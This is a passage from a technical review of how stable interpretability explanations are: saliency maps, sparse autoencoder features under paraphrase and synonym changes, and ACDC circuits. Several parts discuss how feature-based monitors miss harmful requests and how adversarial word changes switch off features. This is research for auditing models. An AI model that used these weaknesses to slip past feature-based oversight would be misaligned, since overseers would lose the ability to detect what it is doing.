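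Their explanation is geometric. All the images that get exactly the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient is at right angles to that surface. A small step along the surface barely turns the gradient where the surface is nearly flat, but where the surface bends sharply, the gradient turns more and other pixels get the highest scores. For example, a step of 0.05 turns the perpendicular by about 0.3 degrees on a circle of radius 10, but by about 29 degrees on a circle of radius 0.1.

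Let n(p) be the gradient at image p, scaled to length 1. For two images p and q on the surface, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ λ · d(p, q),

where λ is the greatest curvature nearby and d(p, q) is the distance along the surface. On a strongly curved surface this distance can be much longer than the straight line between the images, so two very similar images may have very different maps.

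The surfaces of a ReLU network have kinks, where the curvature is infinite and the bound sets no finite limit. The theorem therefore uses softplus in place of each ReLU. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU whose bend gets sharper as a setting β increases, and with it λ is at most proportional to β. In the two-pixel model, the gradient for the second pixel jumps from 0 to 3 at the border. With softplus, it rises from 0.81 to 2.19 over the same step when β = 1,000, and only from 1.49 to 1.51 when β = 10.

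Curvature also explains why the top pixels can't change if every pixel affects the output only through the same single unit, however sharply that unit bends. If f(x) = g(w·x), the gradient is g′(w·x)w. A change in the image multiplies every pixel's score by the same factor, so the order stays the same. The surfaces of equal output are flat here. Ghorbani and colleagues use this model to explain fragility, and Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound on the change in its gradient map:

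‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ ≤ max|g″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

Both analyses account for changes in the size of the scores. A flip requires the scores to change relative to one another, as they do in the two-pixel model, where the first pixel bypasses the ReLU unit.

The cat-shaped map of the dog accurately showed the gradient at that exact image. But when Dombrowski and colleagues computed the map from a sufficiently smoothed network, or averaged it over noisy copies of the image, they recovered the original map. This suggests that the model's response to ordinary-sized changes in the image had stayed much the same, and that only its response to extremely small ones had changed. If so, a doctor who reads such a map as showing where the model found its evidence would be misled, even though the map is technically accurate.

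Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, also attribute inconsistent saliency maps mainly to the trained model. They illustrate how two models can be equally accurate but only one has consistent maps, because its error changes smoothly from image to image while the other's has kinks. A buyer can't tell from test-set accuracy which of the two they have.

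### Models that resist noise

If fragile maps come from fragile models, sturdier models should have better maps. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tested this by comparing a model's robustness at an image, meaning the distance to the nearest image with a different label, with the alignment between the image x and its gradient g:

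a(x) = |x·g| / ‖g‖.

In a linear two-class model without a constant term, alignment and robustness are equal. For the image (3, 4), both are 4 if the gradient points along (0, 1). They reach their maximum of 5 if the gradient points along the image itself, and the saliency map then looks like the image.

Etmann and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on steep gradients, varying its strength. On ImageNet, the models with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment between map and image, and parts of the object became visible in their maps. On MNIST, alignment rose at first and then levelled off. The maps were all made the same way, so much of the visual noise in an ordinary model's map must come from the model. For individual ImageNet images, however, there was no visible correlation between robustness and alignment, so a clear map is no evidence that the model is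 robust on that image. Alignment also doesn't measure whether a map is correct, because a map can resemble a photograph without showing what the model used.

Bhusal and colleagues found that clearer maps aren't more stable by every measure. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to cause as much error as possible, made the maps sparser and reduced how much they changed under random noise. But the maps changed more relative to the change in the model's raw class scores. For plain gradients, this ratio rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

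Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the explanations fluctuate even when the output hardly changes. But adversarial training makes the class scores steadier, so the ratio of change in the maps to change in the scores can rise even as the maps become more stable. Either way, people preferred the new maps. In a study with 65 graduate students, average trust in the model's classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 on a five-point scale.

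### Measurements since 2025

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to distinguish weak explanation methods from weak models. They argue that a model may treat numerically close images differently. For one example image, random changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value led to a wrong label about half the time. Their measure averages the change in the saliency map over images that look alike and get similar scores for the predicted class.

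The tests used an accurate and an inaccurate model trained on each of three datasets, including chest X-rays. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the accurate CIFAR-10 model and fourth on the inaccurate one. On each dataset, the new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both models. It ranked SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, second most stable, but SmoothGrad's scores were the worst at predicting how the output would change when pixels were hidden.

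Kiourti and colleagues required only loosely similar outputs, though. They allowed the class score to differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of nearly 150 if the other scores stay the same. Some of the maps may therefore have changed because the model's output did.

Sengupta and colleagues propose the Explanation Reliability Index,

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ),

where Δ is the average distance between the explanation of an input and the explanations of randomly altered versions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.9921 under noise with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This looks hard to reconcile with an overlap below 30%, but the networks, images and noise differ, and so does the kind of measure. The index uses distances between scores, which can be tiny while the top of the list changes. It also depends on the units: if every score were ten times larger, 0.9921 would become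 about 0.93.

Sengupta and colleagues also report that Integrated Gradients mainly highlighted edges, and that removing pixels in the order of their scores did not steadily lower the model's confidence. Their results for other kinds of data call for caution because their table includes a negative average distance, which is impossible.

The choice of units matters even more in the tests that Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) report in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They introduce ERIG, a method that follows the same path as Integrated Gradients. At each step, it divides the change in output among the pixels, using nearly equal weights unless some gradients stand out. For 100 ImageNet images with 50 random changes each, they report maximum sensitivity and a relative measure, which is the proportional change in the map divided by the proportional change in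 the image. Lower is better for both.

| Network | Measure | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | Maximum sensitivity | 0.687 | 0.139 | 0.00009 |
| ResNet101 | Relative measure | 30.3 | 102.3 | 1.1 |
| ViT-Base | Maximum sensitivity | 0.468 | 0.045 | 0.0003 |
| ViT-Base | Relative measure | 20.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 |

On ResNet101, ERIG looks about 8,000 times as stable as Integrated Gradients by maximum sensitivity but only 28 times by the relative measure. Most of the larger figure reflects how small ERIG's scores are, since it spreads the output over so many pixels. On the same network, SmoothGrad is more stable than Integrated Gradients by one measure and less stable by the other. Even the relative measure is little help in judging whether the top pixels change, because adding the same amount to every positive score lowers the measure without changing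 which pixels rank highest.

Myana and colleagues also split the change in a map into the part from the model's response and the part from the method's weights. They address the right question, but their bounds depend on constants that nobody can generally compute for deep networks.

Stability also varies with the type of network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, with vision transformers, which divide it into patches and relate them to one another. Grad-CAM++, which highlights regions using a network's internal activations, had an average maximum sensitivity of 0.19 on the convolutional network and 17.18 on a transformer called ViT-B/16. For VarGrad, which scores pixels by how much their gradients vary under noise, the average ranged from 0.86 on one transformer to 73.5 on another, Swin-B. A few extreme images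 dominated both high averages, so neither is a good guide to a typical image.

Swin-B groups patches into windows, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* suggests that noise moves patches across the window borders. This explanation seems doubtful because pixel noise changes brightness, not position. Attention Rollout, which traces how the transformer's layers combine patches, scored 0.090 on ViT-B/16, which is very stable, but its maps were nearly flat and located nothing.

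Everyday changes to an image are a fairer test for most users than deliberate manipulation. *AtomEx* (2026) applied pixel noise, brightness changes of 10%, JPEG compression and shifts of 2 or 4 pixels to 92 images of beagles and school buses. Its own method explains a transformer through a simpler substitute model. The regions this method cited were more stable than those cited by Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients under every change, though LeGrad was slightly more stable under most of them. *AtomEx* had its clearest lead under the 4-pixel shift, with a stability of 0.91 against 0.70 to 0.73, but that shift may have favoured its method because it moved the picture by exactly one step of the grid on which the method works. The substitute model kept its decision in all but one case. Of the pixels that supported the label both before and after a change, between 93% and 99.6% stayed in the same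 group. A tester can therefore check whether the substitute still relies on the same component, which an ordinary heat map doesn't show. The check applies to the original transformer only to the extent that the substitute imitates it.

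## Testing sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), unlike a saliency map, has a built-in cutoff for which features count as active. A tester can therefore run the SAE on a text and on a paraphrase, then count the features that are active only for the original. Interpreting these disappearances is harder, because some features stand for concepts and others respond to particular words.

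### Three ways to select the active features

An SAE takes in the model's internal activations at one layer, a long list of numbers h. It gives every feature a score u, turns the scores into values f, and uses the values to rebuild h as closely as it can:

u = W h + b

f = select(u)

ĥ = D f + c

Training sets the weights W and D and the offsets b and c. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, write three common versions of the selection step in the same form:

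- ReLU: fᵢ = max(uᵢ, 0).
- JumpReLU: fᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ is at least a threshold θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.
- TopK: fᵢ = max(uᵢ, 0) if uᵢ is among the k highest scores, and 0 otherwise.

The rules behave differently near the cutoff, as these invented numbers show.

| Rule | Feature's score | Feature's value | Why it switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.01, then −0.01 | 0.01, then 0 | Its score fell below zero |
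| JumpReLU, threshold 0.50 | 0.51, then 0.49 | 0.51, then 0 | Its score fell below its threshold |
| TopK | 1.00 both times | 1.00, then 0 | A rival rose from 0.99 to 1.01 |

With ReLU, a feature's activation falls continuously to zero as it turns off, so comparing activation values shows little difference. Jaccard overlap between the sets of active features still counts this loss as heavily as the loss of the strongest feature. With JumpReLU, the activation drops from the threshold to zero in one step. With TopK, a feature can turn off because another feature's score overtakes it, even if its own score hasn't changed.

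*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls ReLU selection absolute and TopK selection relative, because only TopK makes one feature's activity depend on the others. In the paper's example, an SAE keeps the top two of three features. The first always scores 1, while the others score x + 2 and 2 − x. At x = −2 the scores are 1, 0 and 4, so the first feature is active. At x = 0 they are 1, 2 and 2, so it is inactive. At x = 2 it is active again. If this feature stood for sarcasm, a reader would see sarcasm disappear from the explanation and return, even though the SAE's evidence for it stayed the same. The paper adds that competition can also help by removing a feature from texts where it should not have been active.

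A very small change in scores can replace the last feature on a TopK list. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) measured the gap between the last selected score and the first rejected one in an SAE that keeps 256 of 2,048 features. The median gap was 0.0001, so the safe radius for the complete list is close to zero. They were studying a variant that adds random noise to the scores before selection, and the noise was at least 80 times as large as that gap. When they ran this variant twice on the same token, the two sets of active features had a Jaccard overlap of between 0.075 and 0.29, compared with 0.067 expected by chance. Ordinary SAEs do not add this noise, and a small gap at the cutoff does not put features with much higher scores at risk of being dropped.

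### Interpretable features that fail to fire

The strongly activating texts that give a feature its name can all be about harmful requests even if the feature misses many other harmful requests. Feature sensitivity measures how often that happens. For feature i it is

Sᵢ = E[ P( fᵢ(x′) > 0 ) ], averaged over texts x with fᵢ(x) > 0,

where x′ is a random text with the same meaning as x, or at least with the same property that activated the feature.

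Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated it in four steps.

1. They collected 15 short texts that activate the feature, ten of them the strongest examples available.
2. They showed these to a language model and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. If the examples all mention watermelons, so should the new texts.
3. They ran the SAE on the new texts.
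4. They took the share of new texts that activated the feature as its sensitivity.

The language model was not given a written description of the feature, because an overly broad description would make a good feature look insensitive.

The main test used a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But among 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on at most a fifth. A reader can't pick out the unreliable features by looking at the examples used to name them.

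A low score could also mean that the language model wrote poor examples. To check, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the intended feature, mixed with real activating texts and texts made for other features. People judged 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the real ones indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, and they called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated.

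Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. In a family of SAEs for the same model, it was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The same decline appeared in all seven SAE designs tested, including one designed to cope better with large numbers of features. A wider SAE provides more specific concepts to cite, but each is, on average, a little less likely to appear when it should.

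These averages cover only part of each dictionary. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and features that stopped firing once the examples were shortened. This removed 51% of the sampled features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. The reliability of the excluded features remains unknown.

Low sensitivity matters most to an auditor when a feature doesn't fire. If a "harmful request" feature fires, its known examples give some idea of what the model detected, but the auditor learns little when it doesn't fire unless someone has measured how often it misses harmful requests.

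### Why features drop out after a paraphrase

A test for flips needs a small change to an existing text, but Tian and colleagues wrote new texts. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early language model, and had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts. People checked that each paraphrase kept the meaning.

Developers usually increase the dictionary size together with the active budget k, the number of features the SAE may select. To separate the effects of the two, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary widths and three budgets, three times each. They report results by how often features fire, and call features "rare" if they are active on 0.5% to 5% of the model's activations.

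| Active budget k | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

In a near-tie, the last selected score and the first rejected one differ by less than 0.01. Over the same range of budgets, the SAE reconstructed the model's activations more accurately, and the error at the largest width fell from 1.35 to 0.89. A developer who tunes an SAE by reconstruction error alone will therefore choose the setting with the least stable rare features. Width had little effect on average sensitivity, which was 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features.

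The near-ties suggest why the budget matters. Scores lie closer together further down the ranking, so a larger budget moves the cutoff to where a slight change of wording can reorder many features. If that is right, the features closest to the cutoff should drop out most often. Huang and colleagues took the SAE with 12,288 features and a budget of 128, and divided the selected features into eight equal groups by margin. They measured the margin from the best rejected score, not from the midpoint between that score and the lowest selected one.

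| Margin before the paraphrase | Mean rank before | Mean rank after | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.156 | 120 | 156 | 94.1% |
| 0.156 to 0.337 | 104 | 133 | 89.6% |
| 0.337 to 0.561 | 88 | 120 | 83.0% |
| 0.561 to 0.875 | 72 | 99 | 67.7% |
| 0.875 to 1.31 | 56 | 80 | 44.7% |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 41 | 57 | 20.3% |
| 2.1 to 4.47 | 26 | 38 | 8.0% |
| Above 4.47 | 10 | 13 | 0.6% |

On average, one paraphrase removed about half of the selected features, but almost none of the strongest. The margin alone predicts fairly well which features drop out. Given one feature that dropped out and one that stayed, the one that dropped out had the smaller margin 73% of the time in this layer, and 75% to 85% of the time in six other layers.

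In one example, a feature dropped off the 128-place list when the sentence was paraphrased, although both versions made the same claim. For the original, "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language," the feature ranked 128th, with a score 0.022 above the best rejected feature. For the paraphrase, "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers," it ranked 155th, so at least 27 features that had scored lower than it now scored higher.

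The example doesn't establish that the SAE lost an active feature. TopK selection also applies ReLU, so a feature among the top 128 is still inactive if its score is zero or less. Huang and colleagues warn that this was often true of the original sentences in their examples.

The same problem probably inflates the drop rates in the table. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 pairs of texts, which suggests that they include every selected feature, whether or not its score was positive. In the fourth group, the mean rank after the paraphrase was 99, which is within the top 128, yet 67.7% of the features count as dropped. Many of those features must have stayed in the top 128 while their scores fell to zero or below. The link between small margins and drops is convincing, but only some of the drops can be explained by other features outranking the dropped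 ones.

Features in a JumpReLU SAE don't compete for places, because each only has to pass its own threshold. Huang and colleagues tested a public SAE of this kind for Gemma 2 9B, following 9,174 cases in which a feature was active on the original text. After the paraphrase, 61.8% of the features nearest their threshold dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those farthest from it. The overall drop rate works out to about 24%. Small margins therefore make features unreliable even without competition for places.

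Huang and colleagues present their evidence as showing whether features stay active, and leave open whether a dropped feature is a lost concept. They don't know whether more stable features would make explanations more useful, although they went on to train SAEs to keep features ranked above the cutoff. Most of the evidence comes from one layer of GPT-2 small. The SAEs were trained on activations from single tokens, but in the paraphrase test they received the average activation across a text. The sensitivity figures leave out about 8,800 of the roughly 11,900 working features in the largest SAE, because those features fired too seldom to count even as "rare".

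The absolute figures also vary with the texts and the model. The SAEs with the largest width and budget scored 0.585 on one collection of paraphrases and 0.467 on another. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, 74% of texts had a near-tie at the cutoff, more than for GPT-2, but rare features had a sensitivity of 0.93. Score scales differ between SAEs, so a tester can't use the share of near-ties to compare the stability of two models' features.

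Tian and colleagues found that, at a fixed width, SAEs with more active features were slightly more sensitive, which appears to be the opposite of the budget result. The way they chose examples may explain the difference. They started mostly from a feature's strongest activations, which lie far above the cutoff, and a larger budget lowers the cutoff. Huang and colleagues counted every activation, including the barely active ones that a larger budget adds. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is correct, a larger budget makes a feature more dependable on texts that clearly express its concept and less dependable on borderline ones.

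### What one synonym changes

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller change than a paraphrase in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They made 50 versions of each text, replacing a single word with a synonym each time, and ran them through five SAEs, two for Gemma 2 2B, two for Gemma 2 9B and one for Meta's Llama 3 8B. On average, between 66% and 73% of the top features stayed the same.

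They also tracked individual features in the five SAEs and found that a synonym never switched one on or off.

Both results can hold because the tests covered different features. Li and colleagues tested whether a synonym could switch a feature off by tracking the features with the highest values on the original text. These have the largest margins, and in the GPT-2 experiment such features almost never dropped out even after a full paraphrase. They tested whether a synonym could switch a feature on by tracking the features with the lowest values, many of which probably never fire on any text. The features that one synonym can flip are in between, near the cutoff, and only the comparison of lists included them.

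The tests also differ in what counts as a change. In the list comparison, a feature counts as lost when it leaves the top k, with k taken from the number of features that a different text activates. A JumpReLU feature can leave the top k while its value is still above its threshold, so some of the replaced features may have been active both times.

An overlap of 70% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because unrelated texts share features too. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared active sets for 30 groups of sentences in English and in Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The two versions of a Serbian sentence have the same words and meaning but entirely different tokens. These are the average Jaccard overlaps for JumpReLU SAEs on five Gemma 3 models.

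| Pair of sentences | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in both alphabets | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, same alphabet | 0.54 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different alphabets | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, same alphabet | 0.28 |

For lists of equal length, a Jaccard overlap of 0.54 means that 70% of the features are the same, and 0.28 means 44%. A paraphrase therefore shares many more active features with the original than an unrelated sentence does, but much of that 70% would be shared whatever the second sentence said. Karne concludes that the features depend more on word choice than on the alphabet. But the difference between 0.58 and 0.54 is small for 30 groups of sentences, and he read the features only at the last token, where a paraphrase may end on a different word.

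When Li and colleagues searched for the most damaging small changes to the input instead of using synonyms, they could replace most of the top features and switch off many of the strongest ones.

They used these damaging cases to check whether the model's own representation of the topic had changed. For each of four sets of texts, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations without the SAE. For example, one probe detected whether a prompt was harmful, and another whether a headline was about business. Each was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the share in which it missed the topic rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The model's representation of the topic had therefore barely changed, even though the active set had changed a great deal.

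The harmfulness probe's result stayed the same, which is evidence against interpreting the new features as a change of topic. Some of the feature changes may still have been correct. The probe would give the same result if the model had begun to represent a different weapon, tone or grammatical construction, and separate features might correctly track each of these. The probe also shows only that the topic is still detectable in the activations, not whether the model uses it to produce its answer.

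### Lost concepts and wording features

Feature sensitivity counts it as a failure whenever a paraphrase switches a feature off. That is fair if the feature stands for a meaning, but a language model also has to track spelling, grammar and style, and an SAE trained on its activations will have features for those. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found 114 features in one layer that raise or lower the probability of words starting with a particular letter. Such a feature should switch off when a paraphrase leads to a next word with a different first letter, because otherwise it would no longer match what the model was about to write.

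In other cases the feature responds to wording, but its label describes more than that. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that fire much more on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Other researchers had taken this difference as a sign that the features represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few words typical of reasoning into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of these features.

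For 248 of the features that passed this test, Ma and colleagues had a language model guess what the feature detects and then try to disprove the guess. The model wrote ordinary text that activated the feature, and it paraphrased reasoning so that the feature barely activated even though the meaning was the same. All 248 features failed, and many turned out to respond to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". An explanation that cites "reasoning" for one version of an argument but not for its paraphrase is wrong. The remedy is to rename the feature, because making it more stable would preserve the false label.

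The language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so these results show that such paraphrases exist, but not how often people would write them. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may spread its reasoning over many features, in which case no single feature would pass.

A concept can also remain when a feature is lost, because another feature covers it. *From Tokens to Concepts* (2026) used an SAE to index documents for a search engine and found that one feature often covered several synonyms, and that several features covered the same meaning, such as methods of cooking. If an explanation cites one cooking feature before a paraphrase and another after it, the list of features has changed, but a reader who sees the labels learns the same thing.

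A tester can group features that have the same meaning and count the concept as present if any of them is active. Suppose three features cover a concept, and each has a 0.6 probability of staying active after a paraphrase. If they drop out independently, the probability that at least one stays active is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. They may well drop out together, which would lower this probability.

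A group of features is less stable than a single feature if all of them have to be active. Zhang and colleagues recommend such groups because they can pick out a concept more precisely. On artificial data, a group of four raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.71 to 0.93 for one concept. But if each of the four features independently stays active with a probability of 0.9, all four stay active only 66% of the time.

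Sometimes the more specific feature replaces the general one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how training for sparsity encourages this. A text about algebra is also about mathematics, so an SAE can activate one fewer feature by letting "algebra" represent both. In a milder form, the general feature still activates, but so weakly that a paraphrase can easily push it below the cutoff. A reader who knows that algebra implies mathematics can still infer the general concept from the explanation, but an automated monitor that checks only the "mathematics" feature will miss the text.

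To tell these cases apart, a tester has to look at the features' scores before selection, which show whether the evidence for a feature fell or other features came to score higher. If the score hardly moved, the SAE's selection rule caused the flip, so the flip isn't evidence about the model. If the score fell sharply, the tester can check whether a feature with the same meaning replaced it, and then put the original words into a text with a different meaning. If the feature becomes active again, it tracks the wording. If the score fell, nothing replaced the feature and it doesn't track particular words, the explanation has probably lost a concept that the text still expresses.

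Paraphrases test only half of what a concept feature should do, because a feature that is always active would pass. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) keeps the word the same and varies its meaning. "Space" means a gap both in a jungle clearing and between someone's teeth, so the SAE's strongest feature for the word should be the same in both sentences. It should be different when astronauts walk in space. On 1,112 such sentence pairs with GPT-2 small, ReLU SAEs had the best combined score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK.

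That ranking does not show which SAE's features will flip least. The test compares only the strongest feature, which usually has a large margin. Tian and colleagues also found that ReLU SAEs had the lowest sensitivity of the designs they tried on Gemma 2 2B. A developer choosing between selection rules would need to run both kinds of test on the model they are using.

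## Testing circuits and attribution graphs

Circuits and attribution graphs cite parts of the model itself. When the cited parts change, the model is often still computing its answer the same way, because several different circuits can reproduce the same computation about equally well. But some changes in wording do seem to alter the computation, and comparing lists of parts isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

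Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of prompts that call for the same behaviour. A tester should therefore make a small change to the set, such as rewording every prompt or drawing new examples. An attribution graph explains a single prompt, so a tester can edit that prompt.

### How ACDC decides which connections to keep

Many methods for finding circuits build on activation patching, which takes three runs of the model:

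1. Run the model on a normal prompt and record its output.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information the behaviour depends on, and record the activity of each component.
3. Run the normal prompt again, but give one component the activity it had on the corrupted prompt. If the output changes, that component matters.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. A corrupted version of the prompt has a starting year that ends in 01, so it favours no particular completion. If replacing a component's activation with its activation on the corrupted prompt makes the model predict years before 1517, the component carried information about the starting year.

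ACDC applies patching to single connections, or edges, one after another, starting from the output and working back towards the input. It removes an edge e from the current graph H for good if

D(G, H without e) − D(G, H) < τ.

Here G is the full model, τ is the threshold, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the graph's next-word probabilities are from the full model's. On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

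### Two connections that do the same job

ACDC removes edges one at a time, so each decision affects the next. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information, so the model needs only one of them. A researcher runs ACDC with a threshold of 0.10 on two slightly different versions of a prompt, and ACDC tests A first. The numbers are invented.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence without A | 0.09 | 0.11 |
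| Divergence without B | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Divergence without both | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Edge that ACDC keeps | B | A |

On the first version, removing A raises the divergence by 0.09, which is below the threshold, so ACDC discards A. Removing B as well would raise the divergence by another 1.91, so ACDC keeps B. On the second version, removing A raises the divergence by 0.11, just over the threshold, so ACDC keeps A and then discards B.

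The two circuits have no edge in common, although the model works the same way both times. If ACDC had tested B first, it would have discarded B and kept A for both versions. Conmy and colleagues found one case in their experiments where the order of testing affected the results.

The problem appears when each circuit is tested on the other version. The circuit with only B has a divergence of 0.11 on the second version, compared with 0.08 for the circuit ACDC found there. The circuit with only A has a divergence of 0.08 on the first version, slightly better than the 0.09 of the circuit ACDC chose for it.

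### A copying task with common and rare words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem on a large scale in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each prompt in their copying task contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model should then produce the target word. The rule is the same whatever the words are, so a circuit for copying shouldn't need to depend on them.

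The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text of Pythia, a family of open language models. Each prompt drew all its words from one band, except in a control condition, which drew from all four and chose common words more often. All words were in lower case, and the bands had matching word lengths. For five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, they ran ACDC three times per condition, with new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits.

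The circuits passed the usual checks. In the four larger models, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy, and in all five models, removing a circuit reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%. The researchers then measured the Jaccard overlap between the circuits' edges. They also measured how much accuracy improved when they started with only the edges found in all five conditions and added the rest of a circuit's edges.

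| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain, same band | Accuracy gain, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.366, and two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.385. Most of the difference came from drawing a new sample of prompts, and changing the band added little. The 0.366 overlap alone therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways. But the added difference was statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency did affect which edges ACDC selected.

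Adding edges for one band improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe these edges as specific to one band. However, the gains match the accuracy gap between the core and the complete circuits in every model, so the researchers probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the core. If so, complete circuits work almost as well on other bands as on their own.

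The edges found in all five conditions recovered 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model and 71% in the smallest. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70M parameters. Edges found in only one condition recovered none of the accuracy by themselves. When the researchers scored all edges with a different method, most of the single-condition edges ranked near or beyond the cutoff, while the edges found in all five conditions ranked well inside it. As with SAE features, the citations that changed mostly had small margins.

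Transfer accuracy also depended on direction, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. That is plausible, but it also means a circuit found with common words only partly explains how the model copies rare ones.

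The researchers also swapped internal activity between prompts from different bands, without using the circuits. In models above 70M, the output followed the donor prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. This is limited evidence that the model finds the target the same way in each band, because the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the model may already have computed its answer. Two different ways of finding the target could pass the test if they store the answer in the same form.

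Word frequency did have one real effect inside the models, which was that their predictions settled later for rare words (after 78% to 90% of the layers) than for common ones (after 61% to 72%). Comparing lists of edges would not reveal this delay.

Results were similar on a second task, in which the models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Edges transferred at 94% to 99%, and circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band. The circuits for rare words weren't consistently larger this time, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common words to rare ones.

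### A control with two real mechanisms

High transfer would mean little if every circuit transferred to everything. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of a query word and copies the word that followed it. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a table it memorised in training. Changing the first token changes the computation, much as crossing the three-year threshold does in the lender's tree.

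Seven of the ten models learned both rules. To confirm that the two rules depended on different parts of the model, the researchers disabled the attention heads in the later layers, which should impair copying but not memory. They then disabled the feed-forward blocks in the same layers, which should do the reverse. Six models passed this check, and the researchers ran ACDC only on those.

| | Copying task, common and rare words | Task with two rules |
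|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.385 to 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.366 to 0.763 | 0.211 |
| Transfer of edges between conditions | 81% to 97% | −6% |

A negative figure means that edges found for one rule slightly reduced accuracy on the other. The same tests can therefore detect a change of mechanism when the mechanisms are completely separate. It is less certain that they would detect a partial switch, since a large model may use mostly the same parts for two prompts.

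### Counting connections or whole components

The result of testing a circuit also depends on which edges the tester leaves active. A strict test keeps only the circuit's edges. A coarser and more common test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one outgoing edge in the circuit, including edges that ACDC discarded.

Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the core of edges found in all five conditions. In the smallest model, the core's accuracy was 22 percentage points higher on the coarser test than on the strict one. In the largest, it was 85 points higher, and accuracy on the strict test was only about 12%. Someone using only the coarser test would have judged the core almost complete.

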